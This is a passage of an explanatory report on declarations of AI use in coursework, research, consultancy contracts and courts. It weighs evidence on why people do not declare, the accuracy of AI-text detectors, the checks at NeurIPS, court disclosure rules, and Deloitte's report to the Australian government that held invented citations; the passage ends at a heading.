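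Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and 0.32 when it wrote a review first. All six marked papers down when the statement said that AI had done everything.

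A small drop in rating can get a paper rejected if it is near the cut-off. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers rated highest by one AI reviewer. When Argon gave only a rating, declaring an agent caused 16% of the papers that would otherwise have been accepted to be rejected, beyond the number that a second review would have rejected anyway. If the conference rejected every paper whose author it caught hiding an agent, a selfish author with an acceptable paper would declare only if the chance of getting caught was above 16%.

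Human reviewers may react differently. Leysen and colleagues know of no study testing whether the statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They suggest that conferences could collect the statement without showing it to an AI reviewer, which would reduce D while keeping the record. A university could similarly hide declarations from markers until they have chosen a mark. None of these experiments measured marks on coursework, so the 5 marks in the example remain an assumption.

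Hiding the declaration has a drawback, though, because a tutor has good reason to give a student less credit for an argument that an AI supplied. Some of D is therefore fair judgement rather than prejudice. A ministry that only needs an accurate report may be able to reduce D further.

### What students and researchers say

*Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI* (Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 97 college students who used chatbots in their work. Only nine always disclosed it. Of the 52 who said they had permission to use AI, at least 43 did not always disclose it, although some of their teachers may never have asked for a declaration.

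Of the 88 students who didn't always disclose their AI use, 54% feared that others would judge them, 44% expected a penalty, 39% wanted an advantage over their classmates, and 37% felt that using AI was cheating. Students could agree with more than one reason. To justify not disclosing, two-thirds compared chatbots to tools such as Grammarly, and 57% said that their instructors used AI to write assignments.

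Some of the 15 students whom Adnin and colleagues interviewed behaved much as the inequality predicts. One cited ChatGPT in a course where the instructor had explicitly approved it, and hid it in courses with vague rules. Another adjusted how much she disguised AI text to how strict the lecturer was. For a lenient lecturer she might only "shuffle the points" in the chatbot's answer. These interviews can't show how common such calculations are, because the researchers chose students who had already said they didn't always disclose.

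Researchers have similar fears. Avi Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 of them in responsible AI use, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that they don't declare it mainly because they fear an editor or reviewer will hold it against them. Some also know that publishers rarely check. Staiman reports a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts so that nobody notices. His company edits manuscripts, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, and he gives no figures for how often researchers mention each reason. A survey of 777 researchers, which Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, points to less calculating motives. Some researchers may not declare because they have decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or because using AI now seems normal.

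Wonkhe makes a stronger claim, that declarations are "catching the wrong people" because they penalise honest students and catch none of the heavy users. The evidence comes from focus groups, mainly of student representatives, held in February and March 2026. One languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it "can affect how lecturers mark your assessment". Another student complained that they seemed to be expected to lie on the form. For the heavy users, the report says only that they are "presumably" the least likely to declare honestly.

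Wonkhe may well be right about the direction of the incentive, since a student who had an AI write most of an essay stands to lose more by admitting it than one who had it fix some commas. But the study did not compare declarations with chat histories, or marks with and without a declaration. The focus groups show that some conscientious students fear declaring, but they can't show that declarations catch none of the heavy users or that markers punish students who declare.

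A university can reduce that fear without waiting for better evidence. Loughborough University's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026) recommends treating a declaration as context for the work, not an admission of wrongdoing. It also notes that staff feel embarrassed about legitimate AI use. Glessmer (2025) notes that students want teachers to disclose their own use, but the professor in Schilke and Reimann's experiment lost students' trust by doing so.

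### Pledges and signatures

A pledge could make people more honest by raising h, the discomfort of lying. Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty*, tested 21 pledges on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money from online tasks, then reported their income in a tax game where they could gain by lying (Young, 2025, *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*). Ten of the pledges significantly improved compliance compared with no pledge, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion.

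The other 11 pledges made no significant difference, so the wording matters. According to the blog post *Do "Honest Oaths" Help To Promote Ethical Behavior?*, the pledges that worked best explained exactly what to do or clarified grey areas. Appeals to moral values had little effect. People who typed out the pledge were slightly more honest than those who ticked a box.

A university or firm might therefore get more from "I will note every finding that an AI suggests" than from "I will use AI ethically". The pledge would also have to come before the work starts. Participants in the tax game pledged before they could cheat, whereas most AI-use declarations come after the work is finished. It is uncertain how well a pledge in an online game predicts behaviour over a month of coursework. Many Co-Authors' *Living #24* lists a field experiment in Guatemala that reported no effect from reminding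 people about honesty.

Moving the signature to the top of the form is not a reliable alternative. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of at the bottom. The idea was popular because it cost nothing. In 2020 the original team and two other researchers reported that they couldn't replicate the result. The journal retracted the 2012 paper a year later, after other researchers found strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data from its car insurance experiment. The retraction removes the best-known reason for putting the signature first, but it doesn't undermine Zickfeld's experiment, which compared having a pledge with having none.

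### Whether declaring makes people less careful

A truthful declaration could still do harm if the person who makes it then feels free to check less. A 2005 experiment on conflicts of interest by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore gives some reason to worry about this. Advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about the incentive. A consultant who has declared that AI wrote the code might similarly feel that the ministry has been warned.

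There is little direct evidence on AI declarations. The closest comes from *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which people revised research abstracts and reviewers decided whether to accept them. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the AI-written abstracts whose revisers knew that AI had written them, and 70.6% of those whose revisers didn't know. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.081), but the results give no sign that knowing about the AI made revisers careless. The revisers hadn't declared anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether declaring would have changed their behaviour.

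A form that also asks which checks the consultant did guards against this risk, because they have to do the checks before signing.

### Fees, bonuses and contracts

At work, D and S are often sums of money. Suppose a ministry pays a consultancy €100,000 for the road-accident report and would demand a 10% discount, so that D is €10,000, if it learned that AI had written the code. If the contract lets the ministry withhold €40,000 for undeclared AI use, the consultancy can expect to lose less by declaring only if the chance of discovery is above 25%.

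The ministry could lower that threshold by agreeing a price for the finished report and promising not to reduce it if the consultancy declares AI use. It would give up a possible discount for a better chance of learning which tables to check. The consultancy might still fear for its reputation, since clients in Schilke and Reimann's experiments trusted designers less when the designers declared using AI. The ministry can reduce that fear over time by asking every bidder the same questions and hiring firms that answer them fully.

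Some employees have the opposite incentive. In an April 2025 memo to staff, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, said the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. When a manager rewards AI use, declaring it brings a benefit, so D is negative. A selfish employee then exaggerates whenever the reward is greater than the expected penalty for getting caught. They can make the declaration technically true by asking a chatbot for a draft and ignoring it.

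Overstating AI use wastes the time of anyone who checks AI-assisted work first, and makes a firm look more dependent on AI than it is. The same employee might understate AI use to a sceptical client, so one report could have two false declarations, one claiming too much AI use and the other too little. A firm that wants accurate declarations should not tie them to bonuses or targets.

A severe sanction can also cause over-declaration. If declaring AI use has almost no downside and omitting it could get someone fired, the safest course is to put "AI may have assisted with this document" on everything. The firm can make a blanket statement harder to give by asking which parts the AI produced, and it can treat a false "yes" as seriously as a false "no".

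Unlike most readers of a journal article, client firms can write the duty to declare AI use into a contract. Failing to declare is then a breach even if the report contains no errors. The contract can state the sanction in advance, such as a fixed deduction from the fee, so the client doesn't have to prove how much harm the omission caused. It also has to list which uses must be declared, or an honest consultant could breach it by accepting a suggestion from a grammar checker.

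The clause will still apply to people who forgot to declare. A client could allow corrections without penalty for, say, two weeks after delivery, and send a reminder before that period ends, since asking twice produced many more declarations on the London School of Economics course.

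## Checking a single declaration

A client whose contract penalises undeclared AI use still has to detect it. If a consultant or student declares that they used no AI, a sceptical reader can run the text through a detector, ask for the version history and saved prompts, or question the author in person. A detector takes seconds, reading a version history takes longer, and an interview takes up two people's time. The three checks also test different things, so the most time-consuming isn't always the best.

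### What a detector can show

Detectors are now very good at telling AI-written text from text that a person wrote alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 36,427 documents, including student essays, news articles and peer reviews. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts that AI had generated entirely, as did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that was asked for a verdict. Of 9,687 English documents by human writers, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker, but other studies also report few false alarms. For the detector that wrongly flagged 0.22% of the cancer journals' pre-ChatGPT abstracts, Evanko and Di Natale found even lower false-positive rates on methods sections (0.07%) and reviewers' comments (0.03%).

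Other detectors are less accurate than Pangram. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and reported accuracy scores of 98.2% for Pangram, 90.9% for GPTZero and 89.7% for Originality.ai, which also wrongly flagged more human text. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero gave different results for 118 of 1,000 news articles. An organisation should therefore choose its detector before it suspects anyone. Otherwise, it could keep trying detectors until one gives the result it expects.

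People are much weaker judges. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), admissions staff at an American master's programme rated how likely essays were to be AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the staff would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time.

### How many flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if most of the people it checks are innocent. Suppose a university receives 10,000 scripts with no declaration of AI use, and 5% of the students did use AI. A detector with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 80% of AI-assisted scripts, flags 400 of those 500. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags 190 of the other 9,500 scripts, so 190 of its 590 flags (32%) are wrong. At the cancer journals' rate of 0.22%, about 21 of 421 flags (5%)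 are wrong. In general:

share of flags that are wrong = (1 − p)f ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

Here p is the share of students who used AI, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. If 1% of the students had used AI, 198 of 278 flags (71%) would be wrong at a 2% false-positive rate. A flag is weaker evidence in a class where almost everyone is honest. With 5% of students using AI, the detector misses 100 AI-assisted scripts, whatever the false-positive rate.

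This calculation assumes that any AI use breaks the rules, but many universities and journals let people edit or translate with AI. The cancer journals' detector couldn't distinguish these uses from generating text. A flag is therefore evidence against the statement "I used no AI", but it can't test "I used AI only to translate my draft" or any other claim about the extent of assistance.

Two studies measured how often detectors flag human writing that AI has only polished. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used peer reviews from before ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 research abstracts, about half of them from 2013 to 2015.

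| Study and detector | Fully AI text flagged | Older human text flagged | AI-polished human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, Pangram | 98.3% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Saha and colleagues, GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Karr and colleagues, Pangram | 97% | 0% | 64–80% |
| Karr and colleagues, GPTZero | 84–85% | 0% | 38–49% |

The last column varies so much partly because the two teams meant different things by polishing. Saha and colleagues told the AI to preserve the structure, meaning and technical content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. They also counted only reviews the detector labelled "AI", not those it labelled "mixed". Karr and colleagues asked the AI for better prose that sounded more human, with at least some changes, and counted every score of 0.5 or more. A student who types "improve this" into a chatbot could get either kind of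 edit.

Suppose that 3,000 of the 9,500 innocent students polished their scripts with AI, as their university allowed. If the detector flags 3.1% of polished scripts and 0.22% of the rest, about 107 of the 507 flagged students followed the rules. If it flags 64% of polished scripts, about 1,934 of the 2,334 flagged students did, or 83%.

Dishonest students may have less to fear from detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to avoid detection, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. Saha and colleagues used a different rewriting method on AI-written reviews, but Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them "AI" or "mixed". Detection seems to depend heavily on how the text was disguised, which the person checking a declaration doesn't know.

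### Whom detectors harm

In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advised instructors not to rely on AI detectors (MIT, 2026). The committee accepts that some detectors are reasonably accurate on purely AI-generated text, but says they are unlikely to detect that a student used AI to complete an outline or edit a section. It expects an arms race between detectors and humanizers that helps nobody. It also warns that detectors may misclassify the writing of neurodivergent students and non-native English speakers as AI text, and that policing students damages their trust in their teachers. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's output as sufficient evidence.

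The evidence on non-native speakers is mixed. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones. But people writing in a second language have more reason to use AI to translate or polish their work. Even if a detector flags unaided writing at the same rate for both groups, it could still flag more second-language writers for help that the rules allow.

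Using a general-purpose model as a detector also creates a privacy risk, because an editor who only wants to know whether AI wrote a review could learn the reviewer's name. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous peer reviews from 2020, and it correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them.

### A conference that checked its authors' declarations

In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used both declarations and a detector, Pangram, in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes to the text, and authors had to state how they had used it. The organisers then scored each paper by the share of its passages that Pangram flagged.

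NeurIPS (2026) reports rejecting 178 papers, 18.4% of all submissions, normally with no right of appeal. It rejected 77 of them on a score of at least 0.9 alone. Another 79 scored at least 0.8 and had an author whose other submissions had raised suspicion. The remaining 22 scored at least 0.5, and their authors had either declared no AI use or left the declaration out.

The declaration determined the outcome for those 22 papers. A paper that scored 0.6 could stay in the competition if its author admitted to copy-editing with AI, but was excluded if the author denied using AI. This rewarded truthful declarations but was harsh on anyone whose paper the detector misjudged. Another 123 papers scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and their authors could submit evidence that they had followed the rule. Authors in the group of 22 could not, although some of their papers may have had lower scores. Mistakes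 were probably rare, since none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 scored 0.5 or more, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

The scores depended on passage length, so they didn't measure how much of a paper AI had written. Pangram judges passages of 250 to 350 words by default, and on that setting 42.7% of the submissions scored at least 0.9. When the organisers shortened the passages to about 100 words, only 12.7% of the same submissions did. Shorter passages give a better idea of where the AI text is, but the detector misses more of it.

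The 123 authors had to supply a version history that marked the paper before AI, the paper just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final version. They also had to show that the AI had added no substance and that a person had checked its edits. This tests the claim "I used AI only for editing" much better than a score does, because a reader can compare the argument before and after. But an honest author who had overwritten the early drafts would struggle to pass.

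### Version histories and saved prompts

A version history shows when text was added and how much was added at once. MIT suggests that instructors have students work on platforms that save a version history, and have them submit it with the assignment. If the history shows that a student produced in a few minutes what usually takes hours, the instructor has a reason to ask about it.

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested how much timing alone reveals about AI use. They took records of real writing and programming, some of it done with AI help, and added simulated sessions of someone pasting in nearly all of the work and then making small edits. Their software identified almost all the simulated sessions. It wrongly flagged only one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming records. The test was easier than real life because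 the researchers defined cheating by the same large pastes that the software looked for.

The software had much more trouble distinguishing ordinary AI help from work with little or none. Someone could accept every sentence an AI offers, one at a time, and leave a history that looks like normal writing. Writers in the study who accepted short AI suggestions kept 93% of the AI's characters in their final text. Programmers left unchanged only 14% of the code suggestions they accepted. Counting accepted suggestions would therefore give a fair idea of how much AI prose survives in an essay, but could greatly overstate how much AI code survives in a program.

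Large pastes also have innocent explanations. The author may have dictated the text, drafted it in another program, worked offline or pasted in a template from the teacher. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), a study of an introductory programming course, counted any edit that inserted more than two characters as a paste, which would include a student moving their own code. Davalos and Zhang say that an instructor can use a suspicious timeline to start a conversation, but not to prove misconduct. They want students to know in advance what the software records, and to see the same timeline as the instructor.

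A person can avoid leaving a large paste by retyping the AI's text. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect this from typing rhythm, since people pause and revise differently when they copy or paraphrase than when they compose. For writers and texts new to the software, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 64% to 96%. The method needs a platform that blocks pasting and records every key press, which is realistic in an exam room but not for a report a consultant writes over a month. Kumar cautions, according to his employer, Bucknell University, that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself, partly because keyboards and typing habits differ. Typing patterns also differ between people writing in their first and second languages, so Davalos and Zhang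 recommend measuring false alarms for each group before anyone uses such a system.

Some companies sell process records as proof of authorship. Grammarly advertises a report that colour-codes text as written by the student, generated with AI or copied, and that replays the whole assignment. *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) tested the report and found it accurate on text the tester had written himself but unreliable on text he hadn't. This is a serious weakness because the report is most needed when somebody is lying about how they produced the text.

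Saved prompts reveal more than timing does. They can show that the AI supplied the second argument, or that the author asked only for a translation. They are also the most intrusive record, since a lawyer's prompts, for example, may contain a client's secrets. The author chooses which chats to hand over, so a reader can't tell if one is missing. Watermarks, hidden patterns that some AI models add to their text, are similarly limited. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) explains that a watermark is evidence that an AI produced the text, but its absence doesn't show that a person did. Process records are therefore much better at supporting a detailed declaration of AI use than at confirming that no AI was used.

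### Questioning the author

An interview can show whether the author understands the work. A tutor might ask a student why they preferred one explanation to another, or what evidence would change their conclusion. A student who has no answer probably didn't do the thinking behind the essay.

The answers are weaker evidence of whether the declaration was true. A student who had an AI write the essay could study it carefully and answer every question well, while one who wrote every word unaided could do badly because of nerves or because they are speaking a second language. Asking directly who thought of an idea doesn't solve this, since people who write up an AI's idea often misremember it as their own.

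Specific questions about what the author did are more useful. If a partner asks a junior lawyer which of the nine cases in a memo they read in full, and the lawyer names four, the partner knows which five somebody still has to read.

The main practical objection to interviews is the staff time they require. MIT recommends oral exams and in-class conversations about work done at home, but expects them to take more class time and more teaching assistants, and asks whether the institute should limit class sizes. At 15 minutes each, interviews about all 10,000 scripts in the earlier example would take 2,500 hours. Interviewing only the students whose scripts were flagged would take about 105 hours for 421 scripts, but would miss the 100 AI-assisted scripts that the detector didn't flag, and every invitation would feel like an accusation. Adding 500 students chosen at random would take another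 125 hours, but would catch a few of the missed cases and make an invitation less alarming.

Anxiety is harder to deal with, because some students who know the material well will freeze when a lecturer questions them and may be wrongly accused as a result. A tutor can reduce the pressure by explaining beforehand what kind of questions to expect and letting students bring their essay and notes. After a poor interview, staff should look at the drafts again before deciding on a penalty.

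### Assessment that doesn't depend on the student's word

All these checks come after a student has made a declaration that the university can't readily verify. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that universities should change the assessment instead. They distinguish discursive changes, which are instructions students remain free to ignore, from structural changes, which alter how the task works. A "traffic light" label telling students that an essay is red for AI is discursive. Cameras and police back up a real traffic light, but the label has no comparable enforcement, so it creates what they call an "enforcement illusion". Western Carolina University's *Rethinking Assignment Design in the Age of GenAI* (2026) extends the argument to mandatory declarations.

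The admissions study supports them. Since 2023, applicants to that master's programme had signed a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. Yet in the 2025 cycle, GPTZero classified at least one essay from 56% of applicants as AI-written with high confidence, compared with almost none in the three cycles before ChatGPT affected applications. The programme didn't run a detector on the essays when it made its decisions, so applicants risked little by signing.

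Carrigan (2026) objects that Corbin and colleagues underrate what rules achieve. Stating expectations gets teachers and students talking about AI, lets shared norms develop, and allows a university to pursue misconduct more precisely. NeurIPS illustrates the last point, because the organisers could hardly have rejected papers for AI writing without a rule against it. But they still needed the detector and the version histories to identify who had broken the rule.

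Structural changes can also make an assessment worse. MIT warns that in-class exams leave students less time to think and give them less reason to put effort into long, difficult projects. Lockdown browsers, which block other programs during an online exam, are buggy and feel like surveillance. A university could end up with a secure test of quick answers when it wanted to test whether students could sustain an argument over 5,000 words.

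The brief interview that Ansari proposes for essays avoids much of that loss, because the student still has to produce the essay. The programming course also interviewed students about their code, after allowing them to use AI. A teacher who interviews students can mark what they understand without first establishing who wrote what, so a false declaration matters much less.

### When the work itself has to be right

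The comparison with coursework fails here a second time. A teacher can question the student, grade the answers and throw the essay away. But a judge has to decide a case using the brief, and a bank has to run its payments on the program, so both need the work itself to be correct, however well its author understands it.

A lawyer might explain every step of an argument and still have filed a quotation that a chatbot altered while polishing the text. Interviewing the lawyer could make matters worse if it reassures the supervisor so much that nobody opens the reported cases. A junior programmer may be unable to explain a function that passes every relevant test. That is a good reason to worry about who will maintain the program, but it doesn't mean the function is wrong.

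Consequential work can also have structural checks, but they have to examine the product. A clerk can compare each quotation with the reported case, and a tester can run the program on payments whose correct totals are already known. These checks work whether or not the author declared AI use, and whether or not the declaration was true. A doctor may be able to explain correctly why a patient needs 5 mg of a drug, but if the message says 50 mg, someone has to read the message to find the error.

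## Using declarations in courts, public contracts and clinics

Courts began to ask for AI-use declarations in 2023, months after journals did. Lawyers had filed briefs citing cases a chatbot had invented, and judges wanted some warning. Governments have since faced similar problems with consultants' reports, and clinics with messages to patients.

### Canada's Federal Court

On 20 December 2023 Canada's Federal Court told parties that any document with new AI-generated content must open with a declaration. The sample wording, "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document" (Pharma in Brief, 2024), doesn't identify which content. The court improved the rule in May 2024 by having parties state whether they used AI for the whole document or only for paragraphs that they identify (Federal Court of Canada, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*,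 2024). The court said it only wanted to notify judges and the other parties so that they could "govern themselves accordingly".

Hardly anyone complied. Chief Justice Paul Crampton said on a podcast that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 declared AI use, according to CBA National's *‘If you're going to be using AI, we want to know’*. That is at most about one in 7,000, roughly a seventh of the lowest declaration rate researchers have found in journals.

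Crampton saw three possible reasons: people weren't using AI, didn't know about the rule or were deliberately ignoring it. The first can't be the whole explanation. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reported that by November 2024 the court knew at least some lawyers and self-represented litigants were leaving the declaration out, and that its judges had posted YouTube videos explaining how to comply. The court's website still directed parties to the notice and a video in September 2025.

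Because so few filings declare AI use, a missing declaration is almost no evidence that a filing is free of AI content. Suppose that only 5% of the 2024 filings, or 1,400, contained AI-generated content, and that four of them declared it. A missing declaration would then lower the chance that a filing contains AI content from 5% to 4.99%. If everyone who files had to say whether they used AI, a clerk could at least spot the missing answers.

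### American judges and the Fifth Circuit

In the United States, individual judges and trial courts made their own rules. At least 14 federal trial courts had done so by December 2023, according to eDiscovery Today (2023). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was then considering a certificate for every filing. Lawyers would certify that they had used no generative AI in drafting the document or, if they had, that a human had checked "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis", as quoted by The Texas Lawbook. Because one sentence covered both cases, a judge couldn't have learned from it whether anyone had used AI unless the form made lawyers choose between them.

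eDiscovery Today's *Generative AI Certification Rule* (2024) reports that most of the lawyers who commented on the Fifth Circuit's proposed rule opposed it. By June 2024 the court had dropped it. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that they must already check their filings for truth and accuracy, and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the decision a "wise choice". In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, he and the law professor Maura Grossman said they hoped other courts would follow.

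Some courts did the opposite. The Northern District of Texas, whose appeals go to the Fifth Circuit, has a September 2024 local rule requiring lawyers to disclose AI use under a separate heading on the first page of a brief. In Pennsylvania, Judge José Arteaga issued a more demanding order in May 2025. Anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in one of his cases must disclose this, identify exactly which portions contain AI-generated content, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation.

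Both rules appear in the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales. The report's brief international survey found no consensus between countries. In the United States, the duty to declare AI use still varied from court to court and sometimes from judge to judge, so a lawyer who files the same AI-assisted brief in two American courts may have to make a detailed declaration in one but none in the other.

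### England's distinction between evidence and argument

England is moving towards a narrower rule. Guidance issued to judges in October 2025 accepted that lawyers who use AI responsibly usually have no reason to mention it. A year later, the Civil Justice Council's final report recommended declarations for witnesses but no general duty for lawyers to declare AI use in their own documents, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The recommendations will not bind anyone unless the Civil Procedure Rule Committee puts them into a practice direction.

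An ordinary witness would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement. The working group's reason, quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), is that the evidence should be in the witness's own words. The council would in effect reserve the coursework declaration for the court document most like coursework, since a witness statement and an essay both matter as evidence of what one person knows or thinks. A lawyer's written argument is more like a bridge calculation, because a judge can test it against the reported cases whoever drafted it.

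The word "influenced" may cause trouble because a chatbot can influence witnesses without their realising it. Suppose a witness to a car crash discusses it with a chatbot, which suggests that the other driver was probably looking at a phone. A month later the witness tells a solicitor about the phone and signs the declaration. The witness may believe they saw it, since people who put an AI's idea into their own words often remember it as their own. A solicitor would do better to ask early whether the witness has discussed the events with a chatbot, and to ask for the chat.

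Expert witnesses may use AI, but the council wants those whose reports AI has shaped to give enough detail for the other side to test the evidence. The interim report cites a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of 525 experts had used AI in their work as a witness. It also cites an American case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which an expert used AI to draft his report and accidentally gave the court false information. One UK judge has already instructed experts to be open about their AI use, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

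The council rejected a general requirement for lawyers to name their AI tools. In the interim report, it had worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. A law firm should still record which model it used so that it can trace errors.

The table compares these rules with two others that the interim report describes.

| Court | Who declares | What they declare |
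|---|---|---|
| Canada's Federal Court | Anyone filing AI-generated content | That they used AI, for the whole document or for identified paragraphs |
| Northern District of Texas | Anyone filing an AI-assisted brief | That they used generative AI, and for which parts if the judge asks |
| Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | Anyone using AI for a filing | The use, the portions, the tool and that they verified every citation |
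| New South Wales | Witnesses, and authors of AI-assisted submissions | Witnesses: that AI didn't generate the content. Authors: that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant |
| Singapore | Only people whom the court asks | That they followed the court's guidance on AI |
| England, as recommended | Witnesses and experts | Witnesses: that AI didn't generate or influence the substance. Experts: how it did |

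### Whether existing duties make a declaration redundant

Opponents of court declarations argue that they add nothing to the duties lawyers already have. A lawyer may not mislead a court, with or without AI. If a lawyer cites invented cases, an English judge can reprimand them publicly, make them pay costs, strike out the case or refer them to their regulator or even the police. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman accepts that courts should worry about invented content but sees no cogent reason for a declaration when a human has properly verified the document.

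Declarations also have drawbacks. The Civil Justice Council expects that it will soon be hard to tell when and how a lawyer has used AI, because so many legal tools include it. A court that required declarations would have to decide which uses count, and the answers could prompt further questions and delay. The Texas Lawbook's article predicts "satellite litigation", in which the parties argue about the certificate instead of the case. Garfield Law, a regulated law firm in England, has an AI platform that produces simple court documents under the supervision of solicitors. If the firm had to declare AI use on every document, its declarations would be true but wouldn't help a judge choose which documents to check, because every document would have one.

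Crampton answers that a declaration changes what the other side does. Lawyers normally assume that a case cited by a colleague exists and supports the point. If they know that AI generated the content, they may check each citation much more carefully. A duty of accuracy can't give them that warning, because it applies to all lawyers, whether or not they have checked their citations. In *Noland*, where the lawyer already had that duty, a declaration might have led his opponents to look up the invented quotations.

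The argument that declarations are redundant is weakest for people without a lawyer, who have no professional duties or regulator. The Civil Justice Council acknowledges that a declaration from them might at least alert the court to possible errors, though they might ignore the requirement. It has not reached a view on whether to require one, partly because it doesn't want to discourage people from using what may be their only source of legal help.

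Crampton is right that a warning could be useful, but the Canadian figures show that his court can't count on getting one. If opponents checked only the declared filings, they would check three or four a year. The lawyers who comply may also be the ones most likely to have checked their citations already.

The redundancy argument is weaker against a certificate of specific checks than against a bare statement that AI helped. "I opened every cited case and compared each quotation" is a precise claim that a judge can test. Courts have little reason to require it only from people who used AI, since a quotation can be wrong for other reasons. If every lawyer had to sign it, the court would not have to define AI use, and an honest user would lose nothing by complying. A dishonest or overconfident lawyer could still sign without checking, so the court would need to look up a few citations from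 time to time.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, didn't disclose that the firm had used AI. It contained invented quotations attributed to a federal court judge and cited non-existent reports by experts in law and software engineering (Fortune, 2025).

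An outsider, the Australian academic Chris Rudge, found the errors in the references. The department (DEWR) learned of the problem from the press. Emails it released include a query from a journalist whom "a welfare academic" had contacted, and a deputy secretary's demand that Deloitte respond the same day. The *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Three days later the Department of Finance discussed it with Deloitte.

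Deloitte issued a corrected version dated 26 September. In the methodology section, it now disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps". Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect the report's substance, findings or recommendations. In comments reproduced in *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Rudge called the disclosure a "confession" and argued that the firm had used AI for "a core analytical task". On 14 October Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department. It refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's original value.

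The same disclosure might not have prevented the problem if Deloitte had included it in July. It names the model and its supplier, which would help anyone tracing a faulty model. But few officials who read "traceability and documentation gaps" would realise they should look up the footnotes. They would have needed something like "AI suggested some of the references, and nobody has looked them up". A firm that had to write that sentence would probably look up the references first, which may be the best reason to ask for it.

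The department could also have found the problem without a declaration. If 10% of a long report's references are false, an official who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding a false one. That would take an afternoon and wouldn't require Rudge's knowledge of the field.

Governments can also ask for better records than a declaration. Deloitte's tool ran on the department's cloud account, under the department's licence. A contract could require consultants to work on such an account and keep the logs, so the client could see what the AI produced without relying on the firm's description. The logs would also make it easier to enforce a clause that treats undeclared AI use as a breach.

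### California's rule for messages to patients

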